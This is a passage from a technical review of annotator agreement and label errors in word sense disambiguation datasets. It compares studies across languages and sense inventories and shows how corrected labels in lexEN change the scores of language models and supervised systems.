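A 2025 comparison by Meconi and colleagues, cited by Philippov and colleagues, is more informative about ordinary text because it used a random sample of 400 items from the same starting collection. Measured against the existing labels, a human expert had an F1 score of 91.25 and GPT-4o had 82.5. F1 equals percentage accuracy when the annotator gives exactly one answer to every item, so the expert agreed with the existing labels on roughly nine items in ten.

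This agreement is far higher than the 57% between SemCor and DSO, but the sample wasn't restricted to common nouns and verbs, and the labels had already been through a round of corrections. Newer models score about 95% on lexEN. That doesn't show they outperform the expert, because lexEN labels some items differently and omits others that the lexicographers couldn't settle.

### Arabic and Persian

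The best evidence on how much the dictionary matters comes from Arabic. In *SALMA*, Jarrar, Malaysha and colleagues (2023) had three linguistics students label a corpus of about 34,000 tokens with senses from two dictionaries at once, the *Contemporary Arabic Dictionary* and *Al-Ghani Al-Zaher*. To measure agreement, a second student labelled 250 words from each student's share, 750 in total.

Average Cohen's kappa was 0.90 with the *Contemporary Arabic Dictionary* and 0.79 with *Al-Ghani*. The same students annotated the same words with both, so the dictionary is the most likely reason for the difference. Jarrar and colleagues attribute it to *Al-Ghani*'s definitions, which are shorter and often ambiguous. Agreement also varied more between pairs of students with *Al-Ghani* (standard deviation 0.08, compared with 0.03). There were only three pairs, so the exact size of the difference in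 agreement is uncertain, but four other measures of agreement or error were also better with the *Contemporary Arabic Dictionary*.

SALMA's agreement scores aren't directly comparable with those from English studies like MASC, so they don't show that Arabic senses are easier. The SALMA students scored every sense in a word's entry on a six-step scale instead of choosing one, and Jarrar and colleagues counted a score of 60% or more as acceptance. Suppose a word has six senses, and two annotators each accept a different one. In a study like MASC, they disagree. In SALMA, they agree on four of six judgements, because they both rejected the same four senses. Kappa corrects for some of this, but it still measures agreement on a different task.

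The students also had many chances to align their judgements. They labelled 50 words together in training, then 150 and 300 words separately, comparing answers after each round. During the main annotation, Jarrar and colleagues encouraged them to discuss difficult cases and decide together.

The agreement reported for Persian may also reflect discussion between annotators. In *Persian-WSD-Corpus*, Rouhizadeh, Shamsfard and colleagues (2021) had two native speakers label three news documents with senses from FarsNet, a Persian counterpart of WordNet. The annotators then went over their conflicting labels with a linguist before continuing with the rest of the corpus. Rouhizadeh and colleagues report 90.3% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 for this first step, but don't specify whether they measured agreement before or after the discussion. If they measured it afterwards, the figures show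 how well the annotators could reach a consensus and are weak evidence of how often they would have chosen the same sense independently.

The Persian task was also easier in that annotators had fewer senses to choose from. Nouns in the corpus have an average of 4.0 senses in FarsNet, verbs have 3.3 and adjectives have 1.6, which means many of the adjectives must have had only one sense. In the English test sets, the average word has between 4.9 and 8.5 candidate senses.

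### Which figures can be compared

| Study | Annotators | Items | Inventory | Procedure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-1, 1998 | professional lexicographers | 8,455 instances of 35 words | Hector | independent labels, then arbitration; partial credit | 88–100% with the settled labels; about 95% on repeating the process |
| Ng and colleagues, 1999 | two separate teams | 30,315 sentences, 191 words | WordNet 1.6 after conversion | existing labels from two corpora | 57%; average kappa 0.32 |
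| Passonneau and colleagues, 2009 | six students | 50 sentences for each of ten words | WordNet | independent labels | alpha 0.26–0.67 |
| Passonneau and colleagues, 2010 | five or six students | 100 sentences for each of ten words | WordNet | independent, one sense each | alpha 0.37–0.68 |
| Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2021 | two native speakers | three documents | FarsNet | conflicts discussed with a linguist | 90.3%; kappa 0.83 |
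| Jarrar and colleagues, 2023 | three linguistics students, in pairs | 750 words | two Arabic dictionaries | a score for every sense; discussion allowed | kappa 0.90 and 0.79 |
| Philippov and colleagues, 2026 | three professional lexicographers | 363 disputed items | WordNet 3.0 | independent, with highlighted senses | 46.8–59.0% in pairs; 35.5% for all three; Fleiss' kappa 0.54 |

The two kappas for Arabic can be compared with each other, as can the two rounds of MASC, allowing for small samples and a slightly different group of annotators. Comparing Ng and colleagues' average kappa with the MASC alphas requires more caution, although both groups used WordNet and estimated chance agreement separately for each word. The average alpha over the ten MASC words in 2010 was about 0.5, compared with Ng and colleagues' 0.32. Shared guidelines and a single version of WordNet may have helped the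 MASC students agree, but the two studies also used different words.

The lexEN percentages are close to Ng and colleagues' 57% only by coincidence. Ng and colleagues included nearly every matching sentence for their words, easy or hard, while Philippov and colleagues' lexicographers saw only disputed items. The difference between lexEN's Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 and Ng and colleagues' average kappa of 0.32 is also not evidence that lexicographers are more reliable than other annotators, because the lexEN figure uses chance agreement pooled across items and falls to 0.43 when chance is calculated per item.

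An agreement figure for a specific word is more useful for naming a feature than an average over many words. If a feature is active on some uses of "long", the 2010 alpha of 0.67 gives some reason to expect that other annotators would sort those uses the same way. There is much less reason to expect this for a feature active on some uses of "say", a word with an alpha of 0.37, even if the sense labels come from the same annotators and dictionary.

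## Why annotators disagree, and what merging senses changes

The three lexicographers who reviewed disputed items for lexEN could write a reason beside each answer, and Philippov and colleagues published these notes with the answers. Some disagreements come from how WordNet divides a word into senses, some from the sentence, and some from what annotators know about the world.

### Causes of disagreement

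Some WordNet senses are nearly duplicates. In one item, "says" introduces a quotation from Ray White of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute about "the confirming evidence we all needed". RF chose the sense "state as one's opinion or judgement". PW and PH kept to two plainer senses, "express in words" and "utter aloud", and both noted that the quotation might come from something written. Reading the sentence more carefully wouldn't help anyone choose, because all three senses could describe the same event: a person giving an interview may well express a judgement, in words, aloud.

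Many nouns can refer to an activity or to its product. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", the existing label for "study" was the sense for a detailed inspection, but all three lexicographers chose the sense for a written document. Both senses fit the sentence, but the next sentence mentions "the report", which supports the document sense. Philippov and colleagues see the same pattern in "discovery", "creation" and "sale".

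Annotators can settle a case like this by reading on, but many language models can't. GPT-2 and similar models process text from left to right, so the activation at "study" contains no information from the next sentence. If a probe or feature doesn't match the gold label here, the reason may be that the annotators had evidence the model didn't yet have.

A third kind of disagreement occurs when a specialised sense falls inside a general one. In a report of a court ruling that there was "no evidence the jury was driven by passion", PH chose the legal sense of "evidence" because of the setting. RF and PW chose the everyday sense, a basis for belief, and RF objected that this wasn't evidence presented at a trial. Both choices are reasonable, so annotators would need a rule for when to prefer the narrower sense. The choice is easier when nothing in the text supports the narrower sense. For "the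 past week", all three lexicographers rejected an existing label that meant seven days starting on a Sunday.

The context can also leave two senses open when neither includes the other. For "fundamental insights" into cancer, RF selected two senses and the other lexicographers each chose one of them. RF wrote, "Both senses fit perfectly, and the context doesn't clarify which." Philippov and colleagues removed the item because no two answers matched. Removing such items makes the test set slightly less ambiguous than the text it came from.

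Gaps in WordNet also cause disagreement, because annotators differ in how far they will stretch a sense to cover a new use. At least one lexicographer declined to choose a sense on 77 of the 363 items, but all three declined on only five. One of the five expressed a wish that political leaders were "mute", but WordNet's only sense for the adjective is being unable to speak because of deafness.

Palmer, Dang and Fellbaum (2006), in *Making fine-grained and coarse-grained sense distinctions, both manually and automatically*, found similar causes of disagreement over verbs from the Senseval-2 competition, and also found that annotators sometimes lacked the necessary world knowledge. For sentences about tumours developing, annotators had to choose between a sense for things that originate spontaneously, such as a religious movement, and one for natural growth, such as a flower's. The right choice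 depends on medical facts that few people know.

They also roughly count the causes of disagreement over the verb "develop". In a sample of 50 sentences, 33 labels matched the gold standard. Twelve of the 17 mismatches were between closely related senses. Five of these involved a gap in WordNet or a choice between a general and a specific sense, and the other seven involved vague contexts or missing world knowledge. This covers only one verb, and Philippov and colleagues don't give a similar count for lexEN, so it's unclear how common each cause is in general.

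### Long lists or fine distinctions

A word with many senses usually has finely divided senses too, and either the number of senses or the fineness of the distinctions could make annotators disagree. If long lists overwhelm annotators, software could show them a few senses at a time and keep all the distinctions, but if the distinctions are too fine, someone has to merge senses.

*Number or Nuance* (Brown, Rood and Palmer, 2010) separated these explanations using 40 verbs and two sense inventories, WordNet and OntoNotes. OntoNotes is a large annotated corpus whose lexicographers group WordNet senses into broader ones. For example, WordNet has eight senses for the verb "control", while OntoNotes has two, one for exercising power or keeping something within limits and one for verifying something against a standard.

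Brown and colleagues took about 70 sentences for each verb, half of them with the verb's most common OntoNotes sense. Pairs of annotators labelled sentences using one of three lists:

- every WordNet sense of the verb
- every OntoNotes sense of the verb
- a short list of only those WordNet senses that make up the most common OntoNotes sense.

They used the short list only for sentences that already had that OntoNotes sense, so it should have contained a suitable answer.

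| Comparison | Average senses per verb | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All WordNet senses and all OntoNotes senses | 14.6 and 6.2 | 56% and 91% |
| All WordNet senses and the short WordNet list | 14.6 and 5.6 | 59% and 53% |
| The short WordNet list and all OntoNotes senses | 5.6 and 6.2 | 53% and 91% |

Cutting the WordNet list from an average of 14.6 senses to 5.6 didn't improve agreement, which fell from 59% to 53%. The drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), and 40 verbs are too few to rule out a small effect in either direction. But chance agreement is usually higher with a shorter list, so correcting for chance would probably make the drop larger. Replacing the short list with OntoNotes senses raised agreement by 38 points, although the two lists were about the same length.

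Brown and colleagues give a smaller figure for this last effect, 19.3 points after controlling for the number of senses. This is puzzling, because the lists hardly differed in length and the control should have changed little. Their regression probably coded the two conditions as −1 and +1, which would make the coefficient half the difference between them. Doubling it gives 38.6 points, almost exactly the raw difference. Doubling their estimate of 16.2 points for the first comparison gives 32.4, also close to the raw difference of 35.

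These results fit the MASC project's conclusion that the length of the list doesn't explain which words are hard to label. However, the comparison with OntoNotes has some weaknesses. The annotators weren't the same people, the short list covered only half of the sentences, and all the words were verbs. More importantly, the OntoNotes project had already revised its senses to improve agreement, so they differ from WordNet's in more than breadth.

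### Three ways to merge senses

For each word, OntoNotes lexicographers draft a set of broad senses, and annotators try it on 50 sentences. If they agree on more than 90%, the draft becomes final. Otherwise the lexicographers revise it and test it on new sentences. If the revised version also fails, they revise it once more and use the result regardless. By 2009 the project had covered about 2,000 common verbs this way, with agreement of at least 87%.

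This is a sensible way to build a reliable inventory, but it makes high agreement a requirement of the design. The 91% agreement in Brown and colleagues' experiments therefore shows that lexicographers can find broad senses that people apply consistently, but not that any equally broad senses would work as well.

Palmer and colleagues grouped the senses of 29 Senseval-2 verbs, which averaged 16.3 senses each, without first testing the groups on sentences. Two people independently grouped each verb's senses, and a third settled the differences. They considered the grammar of each sense, the kinds of things it applied to, whether it involved creating something or changing it, and whether it belonged to a specialised subject.

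For example, they merged three senses of "play": playing music on an instrument, playing a melody, and performing on a particular instrument. Anyone who plays a tune on the flute does all three. In WordNet, these senses have three different parents ("perform", "recreate" and "sound"), so merging senses that share a parent would have left them separate.

The original annotators had agreed on 71% of labels, and counting labels from the same group as a match raised this to 82%. When Palmer and colleagues instead assigned senses to groups at random, keeping the number of groups for each verb the same, agreement rose to only 74%. So about 3 of the 11 points came from having fewer categories, and the other 8 from which senses were grouped together.

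In a later experiment, annotators chose directly from the sense groups and agreed 86% of the time. This partly answers Artstein and Poesio's warning that merging labels afterwards is not the same as annotating with fewer categories. Direct annotation gave slightly higher agreement than merging existing labels, though the groups also had more explicit criteria by then.

Ng and colleagues used an algorithm to group senses, based on the sentences that appear in both SemCor and the DSO corpus. For each word, the algorithm tries every merger of two senses, keeps the one that gives the highest kappa, and repeats until kappa reaches 0.8.

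The merged classes can look sensible. Agreement on the noun "change" rose from 38% to 100% once the algorithm had merged its senses into two classes, roughly alteration and coins. For "field", the algorithm kept land separate from academic subjects.

The method failed for 96 of the 191 words because the algorithm merged every sense into one before kappa reached 0.8. For the other 95, average kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.86 for nouns and from 0.44 to 0.85 for verbs. Their average number of senses fell from 7.6 to 4.0 for nouns and from 12.8 to 5.6 for verbs.

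The improvement for the successful words is also hard to interpret, because Ng and colleagues measured it on the same labels the algorithm had used to choose the mergers. Brown and colleagues point out that nobody annotated text with the new classes. Testing the classes on new sentences would show how much of the gain came from fitting the habits of two particular teams. The failures don't prove that half of the words lack reliable distinctions, because the algorithm never undoes a merger, so it can miss a better grouping.

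### Regrading the lexEN choices

Philippov and colleagues rescored their lexicographers' answers with broader senses, using a table that assigns 10,412 WordNet senses to 6,505 concepts. Two lexicographers' answers now matched if the table assigned their senses to the same concept.

The share of items on which all three agreed rose from 35.5% to 63.1%, and Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.537 to 0.740. Agreement became unanimous for "says", "evidence" and "fundamental".

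Of the 234 items without a unanimous answer, there were 162 on which all three lexicographers chose a sense but didn't agree. Merging senses made about 100 of these unanimous, or roughly 60%. On the other 72, one lexicographer declined to answer and another chose a sense, so no merger could reconcile them. These 72 items, where the lexicographers disagreed about whether WordNet had a suitable sense at all, make up more than half of the 134 still without agreement. To settle the remaining disagreements, a broader inventory would need new senses as well as fewer distinctions.

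As with the Senseval-2 verbs, having fewer categories would by itself have raised agreement. Philippov and colleagues therefore created 1,000 random groupings. Each kept the number and sizes of the real groups for every word but assigned the senses to them at random. For example, if the real grouping split a word's five senses into groups of three and two, so did each random one.

The real grouping raised kappa by 0.203, more than any of the 1,000 random groupings. The random groupings raised it by 0.093 on average, and 97.5% of them raised it by no more than 0.127. So an arbitrary merger would produce a little under half of the gain, and the rest comes from merging senses that the lexicographers confused. This control doesn't depend on choosing the right formula for chance agreement, because the real and random groupings give annotators the same number of options.

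But almost any grouping that puts similar senses together should beat random groups, so the control can't show that this grouping is the best one or that its boundaries are in the right places.

There is also a conflict of interest, which Philippov and colleagues disclose. The grouping belongs to Glite, the language-learning company where most of them work, and Glite uses it in its product. They say that the company developed it before the study and independently of it. To check that the result doesn't depend on this grouping, they repeated the scoring with three public inventories:

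| Inventory | Average classes per word | Fleiss' kappa | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet senses | 5.50 | 0.537 | |
| Glite | 3.34 | 0.740 | 0.203 |
| WordNet supersenses | 2.86 | 0.683 | 0.146 |
| Coarse Sense Inventory | 4.40 | 0.645 | 0.108 |
| WordNet Domains | 2.74 | 0.575 | 0.038 |

Supersenses group senses by the lexicographers' file they belong to, and WordNet Domains groups them by subject area. Both merge more senses than Glite, leaving fewer classes per word, but gave smaller gains, so more merging can't explain Glite's advantage over them. The Coarse Sense Inventory merges less than Glite, which may partly explain its smaller gain.

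Kappa also puts the public inventories at a disadvantage because their classes apply across many different words, which raises the estimate of chance agreement, whereas the fine senses and Glite concepts have almost no chance agreement under the pooled formula. The share of non-unanimous items that became unanimous doesn't have this problem. Glite still did best on this measure, at 43% compared with 26% to 38% for the other inventories, but kappa overstates its lead.

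Philippov and colleagues also compared the groupings with five professional dictionaries, using 100 words with several senses. Glite matched the dictionaries' consensus for 76.5% of the divisions, the Coarse Sense Inventory for 72.9%, and supersenses and WordNet Domains for about 58% each. This suggests that Glite's grouping is reasonable by lexicographers' standards. They could not include OntoNotes because it has restrictive licensing and no public mapping to WordNet 3.0.

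### Whether words have a fixed list of senses

Researchers who merge senses treat disagreement as a sign that the list of senses is too long. Some lexicographers doubt that words have a fixed list of senses. Adam Kilgarriff titled a 1997 paper "I don't believe in word senses", and Patrick Hanks titled one in 2000 "Do word meanings exist?" If they are right, there may be no correct sense for annotators to find, so annotators who disagree aren't necessarily making a mistake.

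Differences between dictionaries support this view. Palmer and colleagues compared WordNet's entry for "shake" with the one in Hector, the dictionary used for Senseval-1. Hector has separate senses for shaking hands, shaking a fist and shaking one's head, which WordNet doesn't distinguish, but it lacks WordNet's distinctions between gentle tremors, rapid vibrations and swaying. Both are sensible ways to divide the word, so neither is the single correct list of its senses.

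But Palmer and colleagues found that nearly all the senses in both dictionaries fit into five broad divisions of "shake", including trembling, making a gesture and being emotionally shaken. This suggests that lexicographers can recognise the same larger distinctions even when they differ about details. However, "shake" is only one verb, and Palmer and colleagues say it was unusually easy to group.

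A related objection is that a sense can fit a sentence to some degree. Katrin Erk, Diana McCarthy and Nicholas Gaylord reported in 2013 that annotators who could rate how well senses applied gave graded judgments rather than all-or-nothing ones. This could explain a lot of disagreement. Suppose two annotators both think two senses of "fundamental" fit a sentence equally well. If they have to choose one, and each picks at random, they will disagree half the time even though they understand the sentence the same way.

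However, graded ratings don't prove that meanings are graded. Someone might give two senses middling ratings because both partly apply, or because only one applies and they aren't sure which. RF's comment about "fundamental" suggests both explanations. Saying that the senses "fit perfectly" implies that both apply, but saying that the context doesn't "clarify which" implies that only one does. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask annotators how certain they are as well as how well each sense fits.

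Bradley Hauer and Grzegorz Kondrak defend discrete senses. In *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021), they propose that two uses of a word have the same meaning if and only if they have the same WordNet sense. They test this with Word-in-Context (WiC) data, pairs of sentences that share a word, labelled by whether the word means the same in both. If they are right, people who have never seen WordNet's list of senses should still draw roughly the same distinctions.

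The original WiC dataset can't test this, because its labels came from WordNet. Hauer and Kondrak instead used MCL-WiC, whose annotators consulted several other dictionaries and reached a kappa of 0.968. They took 60 random pairs and chose a WordNet sense for each use without looking at the MCL-WiC labels. Their choices implied the same answer as the labels in 55 pairs, or 92%.

They attribute the other five to faults in the data. Two involved errors in splitting the text into words, and two involved senses missing from WordNet, such as the "breach" of a whale leaping out of the water. The fifth was "campaign", which the MCL-WiC annotators judged to have the same meaning in an election campaign and a campaign to change behaviour. Hauer and Kondrak call this an annotation error because the *Oxford English Dictionary* has separate senses for the two.

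The "campaign" case is a problem for their argument because people saw one meaning where WordNet lists two, as critics of fine senses would predict. If such cases count as human errors whenever some dictionary makes the distinction, very little could count against the hypothesis. One case in 60 is little evidence for the critics, but the sample is small (the 95% confidence interval for the 92% is about 82% to 96%), and the people who proposed the hypothesis also assigned the senses.

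It's also unclear how many of the 60 pairs tested a fine distinction. If a pair contrasts a river bank with a money bank, WordNet and a much coarser inventory give the same answer, so the result supports both equally. Only pairs that WordNet separates and a coarser inventory doesn't could support WordNet's finer distinctions. Hauer and Kondrak don't compare WordNet with a coarser inventory.

The original WiC dataset provides some evidence that annotators disagree more about fine sense distinctions. Its creators removed pairs that depended on such distinctions, and Hauer and Kondrak report that agreement was only 57% on those pairs, compared with 80% on the rest. With two possible answers, 57% is not far above chance. The near-perfect agreement on MCL-WiC doesn't contradict this, because its annotators could look up the answer in dictionaries and its creators selected the pairs by hand.

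Hauer and Kondrak also tested the hypothesis by using ESCHER, a word sense disambiguation system, to choose a WordNet sense for each word in 975 MCL-WiC pairs. They predicted "same meaning" whenever the two senses matched. The method was right 78.5% of the time, close to the 77.9% they had estimated from ESCHER's usual accuracy, assuming that the hypothesis was true. This match is weaker support than it appears, because the estimate also assumed that ESCHER was equally likely to choose any wrong sense, while real systems probably confuse similar senses more often than unrelated ones.

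Their argument requires every use of a word to have exactly one sense, and they support this by noting that words in SemCor are rarely tagged with more than one. That might only show how people annotate when they expect a single answer. In Palmer and colleagues' final Senseval-2 data, 84 of more than 5,000 items had several senses. Annotators had selected several senses substantially more often before adjudication, so the final labels made the verbs' senses look more distinct than the annotators' own answers did.

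Another test would be whether judgments of sameness are consistent across three or more sentences. If senses are discrete, a word that has the same meaning in sentences 1 and 2, and in sentences 2 and 3, must have the same meaning in 1 and 3. Gradual changes of meaning could break this rule. In ChainNet, Hall Maudslay and colleagues link the act of marching to a procession of marchers, and the procession to "the march of science". Each change in meaning is small, but walking in step has little to do with scientific progress. People who judged each neighbouring pair to have the same meaning might well say that the first and last differ.

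ChainNet also gives some idea of which sense boundaries people agree on. Hall Maudslay and colleagues measured how similarly annotators divided a word's senses into unrelated families, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. It averaged 0.84 between annotators and 0.93 when the same annotator repeated the task. Annotators had more trouble choosing the central sense within a family, with a kappa of 0.61, and said the choice was sometimes arbitrary because the senses were so similar.

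People seem to agree fairly well about homonyms, such as the two kinds of bank, and less well about closely related senses. The 0.84 may somewhat overstate agreement, because most words have only one family of senses, and people who all leave a word undivided count as agreeing perfectly.

The evidence suggests that some sense distinctions, like that between alteration and coins for "change", are clear enough to treat as discrete, while others, like those between the senses of "say", may not correspond to any difference that readers notice. Hauer and Kondrak's results are compatible with this, because they mostly show that WordNet separates clearly different meanings.

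### What broader senses lose

If the aim were only to maximise agreement, the best inventory would have one sense per word. An inventory that separated only unrelated senses would come close to this. Nouns in ChainNet have an average of only 1.23 unrelated families of senses, although each has at least two WordNet senses. Labels at this level could separate a river bank from a financial bank, but they would not distinguish between the senses of most words.

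Merging senses also discards some distinctions that people make reliably. In "the sound of bells... calling the faithful to evensong", all three lexicographers chose the sense for commanding someone to come rather than the one for calling a meeting. PH explained that the first applies to people and the second to the meeting itself. The lexicographers were unanimous about the exact WordNet sense on 124 of the 363 disputed items, so a fine distinction can still be clear enough to agree on.

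Glite's grouping removes at least one such distinction. For "negotiation text", the lexicographers all chose one sense and three language models all chose another, but both senses have the same Glite concept, so the score doesn't show the difference between people and models.

To examine what is lost when senses are merged, Palmer and colleagues asked native speakers of four languages to translate the verb "develop" in WordNet's example sentences. In Portuguese, nearly every sense had the same translation, so even the broad groups of senses were finer than necessary. German speakers mainly used two verbs, but these didn't neatly match the groups. Chinese and Korean had almost as many translations as WordNet had senses.

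This suggests that fine senses can capture real differences in use, even when English speakers struggle to label them. It doesn't show that "develop" has that many meanings in English, since translators may choose different verbs only because those verbs go with different nouns. How useful a distinction is depends on the purpose, and groups of senses that work for translating into Portuguese may be too broad for translating into Korean.

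When the purpose is to name a feature, the choice of grouping can change how well a label seems to fit. One lexEN sentence mentions "stakes in just two of the 10 auctioned fields", where "fields" means areas with something valuable underground. WordNet lists this sense separately from the farmer's field. Glite's grouping keeps the two apart, but supersenses merge them because both are places. Suppose a feature is active on oil fields and diamond fields but never on wheat fields. With Glite's labels, it could match one sense exactly. With supersenses, the same feature on the same text would seem to miss a large part of the sense it was meant to detect.

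## Errors in sense-labelled data and their effect on scores

Most sense-labelled datasets give each item a single gold label, and a system loses credit whenever its answer differs. Researchers call faults in these labels "noise", but the word covers three different problems:

- A plain mistake is a label that no careful reader would defend. In a test sentence about "close ties with the Iraqi Oil Ministry", the original label for "ties" was the sense for a contest that ends level.
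- A defensible alternative is a reasonable answer that the label leaves out. In "my aunt grows chestnuts", the word could mean the trees or the nuts.
- Some items have no good answer. Mangroves provide "nurseries" for fish, but WordNet 3.0 has no sense of "nursery" that fits, and the original label was the one for a greenhouse.

All three examples come from *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation* by Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022). The researchers asked an expert linguist to check almost every test item with more than one candidate sense in the standard English collection, excluding SemEval-07. They also looked separately at items that all seven of the systems they studied got wrong.

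| Linguist's verdict | All 5,523 items | 500 items every system missed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing label is right | 72.6% | 44.6% |
| Another sense is also right | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| Label has a wrong sense | 8.0% | 17.8% |
| WordNet has no suitable sense | 6.8% | 14.2% |
| Wrong part of speech, base form or word division | 3.2% | 3.0% |

An item that every system misses is therefore more than twice as likely as an average item to be labelled with the wrong sense. But the linguist found nothing to change in 45% of these items.

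These percentages come from the judgments of one linguist, who could see the existing labels, which probably made it easier to accept them. A second linguist might also have distinguished "wrong" from "also right" differently.

### Random errors

Suppose a word has two senses. A system chooses the right one with probability a, and each gold label is wrong with probability e, whether or not the system is right about that item. The system's answer matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, so its observed score is

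$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, this is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. The system loses nine points because of errors in the labels, and even a perfect system would score only 0.90.

Random errors also shrink the differences between systems. If two systems have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, their scores differ by

$$s_1 - s_2 = (1-2e)(a_1 - a_2)$$

With 10% label errors, true accuracies of 95% and 90% become scores of 86% and 82%. The better system still scores higher on average, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. If both systems answer the same items, detecting the gap takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² ≈ 1.6 times as many items as it would with error-free labels, where e is the label error rate.

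Someone who knows the fraction of wrong labels, e, can calculate the true accuracy, a, from the measured score, s, using a = (s − e)/(1 − 2e). The result is sensitive to e. A score of 0.86 implies a true accuracy of 0.90 if 5% of labels are wrong, 0.95 if 10% are, and 0.97 if 12% are.

With more than two senses, a wrong answer usually won't match a wrong label. If both are spread evenly over the K − 1 other senses, the score is

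$$s = a(1-e) + \frac{(1-a)e}{K-1}$$

For K = 5, the example gives 0.856 instead of 0.86. When K is large, the score is close to a(1 − e), so label errors lower a system's score by about ae.

### Errors that a system shares with the labels

The formulas above assume that label errors have nothing to do with the system's own errors. To drop this assumption in the two-sense case, let q be the share of items on which both the system and the label are wrong. They are both right on a share a − e + q, so

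$$s = a - e + 2q$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a system that always picks the correct sense scores 0.90. A system with a true accuracy of 0.85 scores higher, at 0.95, if it repeats all of the annotators' errors, because those wrong answers are counted as correct.

If annotators default to the most frequent sense, their errors could narrow the measured gap between a simple program and a perfect one. WordNet lists a word's senses roughly in order of frequency, so researchers use the first sense as a proxy for the most frequent. Suppose the first sense is right for 70% of items, and annotators wrongly choose it for another 10%. A program that always answers with the first sense is right 70% of the time but scores 80%, while a perfect system scores 90%. The errors reduce the gap between them from 30 points to 10. Random errors at the same rate would have reduced it to 24.

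Systems are biased towards the first sense. Maru and colleagues found that the seven systems chose it for between 69% and 81% of items, although it was a correct answer for only 65%. On the items that all seven got wrong, they chose the first sense at least 63% of the time, although it was correct for only 2% of them.

Some evidence suggests that annotators, too, favour a word's first WordNet sense. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, had workers on Mechanical Turk label about 1,000 sentences for each of 45 words, with up to 25 workers per sentence, and used a statistical model to estimate the true senses. For the verb "add", workers were right on average 90% of the time when the true sense was the first in WordNet, but only 19% of the time when it was the seventh. The workers' majority votes also chose sense 1 considerably more often than the 51%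 the model estimated. Passonneau and Carpenter describe the bias as fairly small for most words.

### Correcting the test labels

Maru and colleagues' linguist then corrected the test set, replacing wrong senses and adding senses where more than one fitted. This left 4,917 items. Six of the seven systems gained between 3.0 and 3.6 points on the new labels, and their ranking didn't change.

The exception was SyntagRank, which gained only 1.6 points. It was the least accurate system, and random errors lower a weak system's score less, so it had less to gain from their removal. SyntagRank also chooses the first sense more often than any of the others, so we'd expect a small gain if the old errors favoured first senses. However, the old test labels don't seem to have overused first senses on balance, because a rule that always picks the first sense gained 2.4 points when Philippov and colleagues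 rescored it with the same corrections.

To make lexEN, Philippov and colleagues started from Maru and colleagues' labels and applied a rule they had fixed in advance to the 363 items their lexicographers reviewed. If at least two of the three chose the same sense, it became the label. If at least two declined to answer, or no two agreed, the item was removed from the test set. The results were:

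- 211 items got a new label
- 96 kept the old one
- 56 were removed.

Some of the new labels correct plain mistakes, but others may replace one defensible answer with another. In a description of an English village where "an ancient stone church stands amid the fields", the label for "fields" changed from the sense for open, level land to the one for enclosed farmland, although the sentence could describe either. The lexicographers were unanimous on only 124 of the items that stayed in, so at least 87 of the 211 changes had the support of only two of the three lexicographers. lexEN accepts only the majority's answer for these, so a system that gives the third lexicographer's answer is marked wrong.

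Dividing 211 by 4,917 gives about 4%, which is not a reliable error rate for Maru and colleagues' labels because the lexicographers saw only the items that GPT-5.5 had flagged. Requiring objections from five of its variants instead of six would have added 59 items, and counting any objection would have made a pool of 867. Nobody reviewed the other 4,554 items, so mistakes that GPT-5.5 shares with the labels remain in the data. The 211 also include defensible alternatives, so the figure is too high as a count of mistakes.

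Philippov and colleagues checked the labels with five model families that had no part in choosing the items. All five rejected the label on 16 of the 4,554 unreviewed items (0.35%), and at least four did on 51 (1.1%). The researchers don't claim an overall error rate. These figures are the closest they give to one, and they leave out any error that the models share.

### How the corrections changed the ranking

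Philippov and colleagues scored the same answers against all three sets of labels, using the 4,861 items that remain in lexEN.

| System | Original labels | Maru and colleagues | lexEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.2 | 88.1 | 90.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 81.8 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
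| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Always the first sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

SANDWiCH and ConSeC are supervised systems, trained on sense-labelled text. SANDWiCH scored highest on the original labels but ranked sixth on lexEN. It was already sixth with Maru and colleagues' labels, so the change in ranking doesn't depend on the items GPT-5.5 selected.

Correcting the test labels raised GPT-5.5's score by 6.4 points and ConSeC's by 2.4, but lowered SANDWiCH's by half a point. Random errors can't explain these differences, because they lower a system's score roughly in proportion to its accuracy, so ConSeC should have gained almost 6 points. One likely reason is that ConSeC and SANDWiCH learned labelling habits from their training data that the original test annotators shared, so the uncorrected test counted some of their mistakes as correct.

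When the lexEN labels replaced those of Maru and colleagues, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. For ConSeC, 113 changed from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong, so most of the changes cancelled out.

Much of the effect comes from fine distinctions between senses. With Glite's broader concepts, GPT-5.5 scores 94.7% on the original labels and 98.7% on lexEN, a gain of 4.0 points, compared with 10.2 points with the finer senses.

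### Relabelling SemCor

Errors in the training data could also have lowered the supervised systems' scores. To test this, Philippov and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.5 and the openly available Gemma 4 31B, independently relabel all 226,036 sense annotations in SemCor. They gave each model the word in context and the full list of WordNet senses.

GPT-5.5 disagreed with the original label on 21.3% of instances and Gemma on 21.9%. For verbs, the rates were 29.9% and 30.9%. These aren't error rates, because no lexicographer checked the new labels and many of the changes were between senses with nearly the same meaning. In one sentence about "restricting" employee benefits, for example, GPT-5.5 replaced the sense "place restrictions on" with "place limits on".

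Philippov and colleagues then retrained three supervised systems from 2020 and 2021, changing only the training labels. BEM compares a numerical representation of the word in context with one of each gloss. ESCHER reads the sentence together with all the candidate glosses and picks one out, and ConSeC is an extension of ESCHER. Their scores on the original test labels, which the relabelling had left alone, were:

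| System | Trained on original SemCor | Trained on GPT-5.5's labels | Trained on Gemma's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 | 81.1 | 79.8 |
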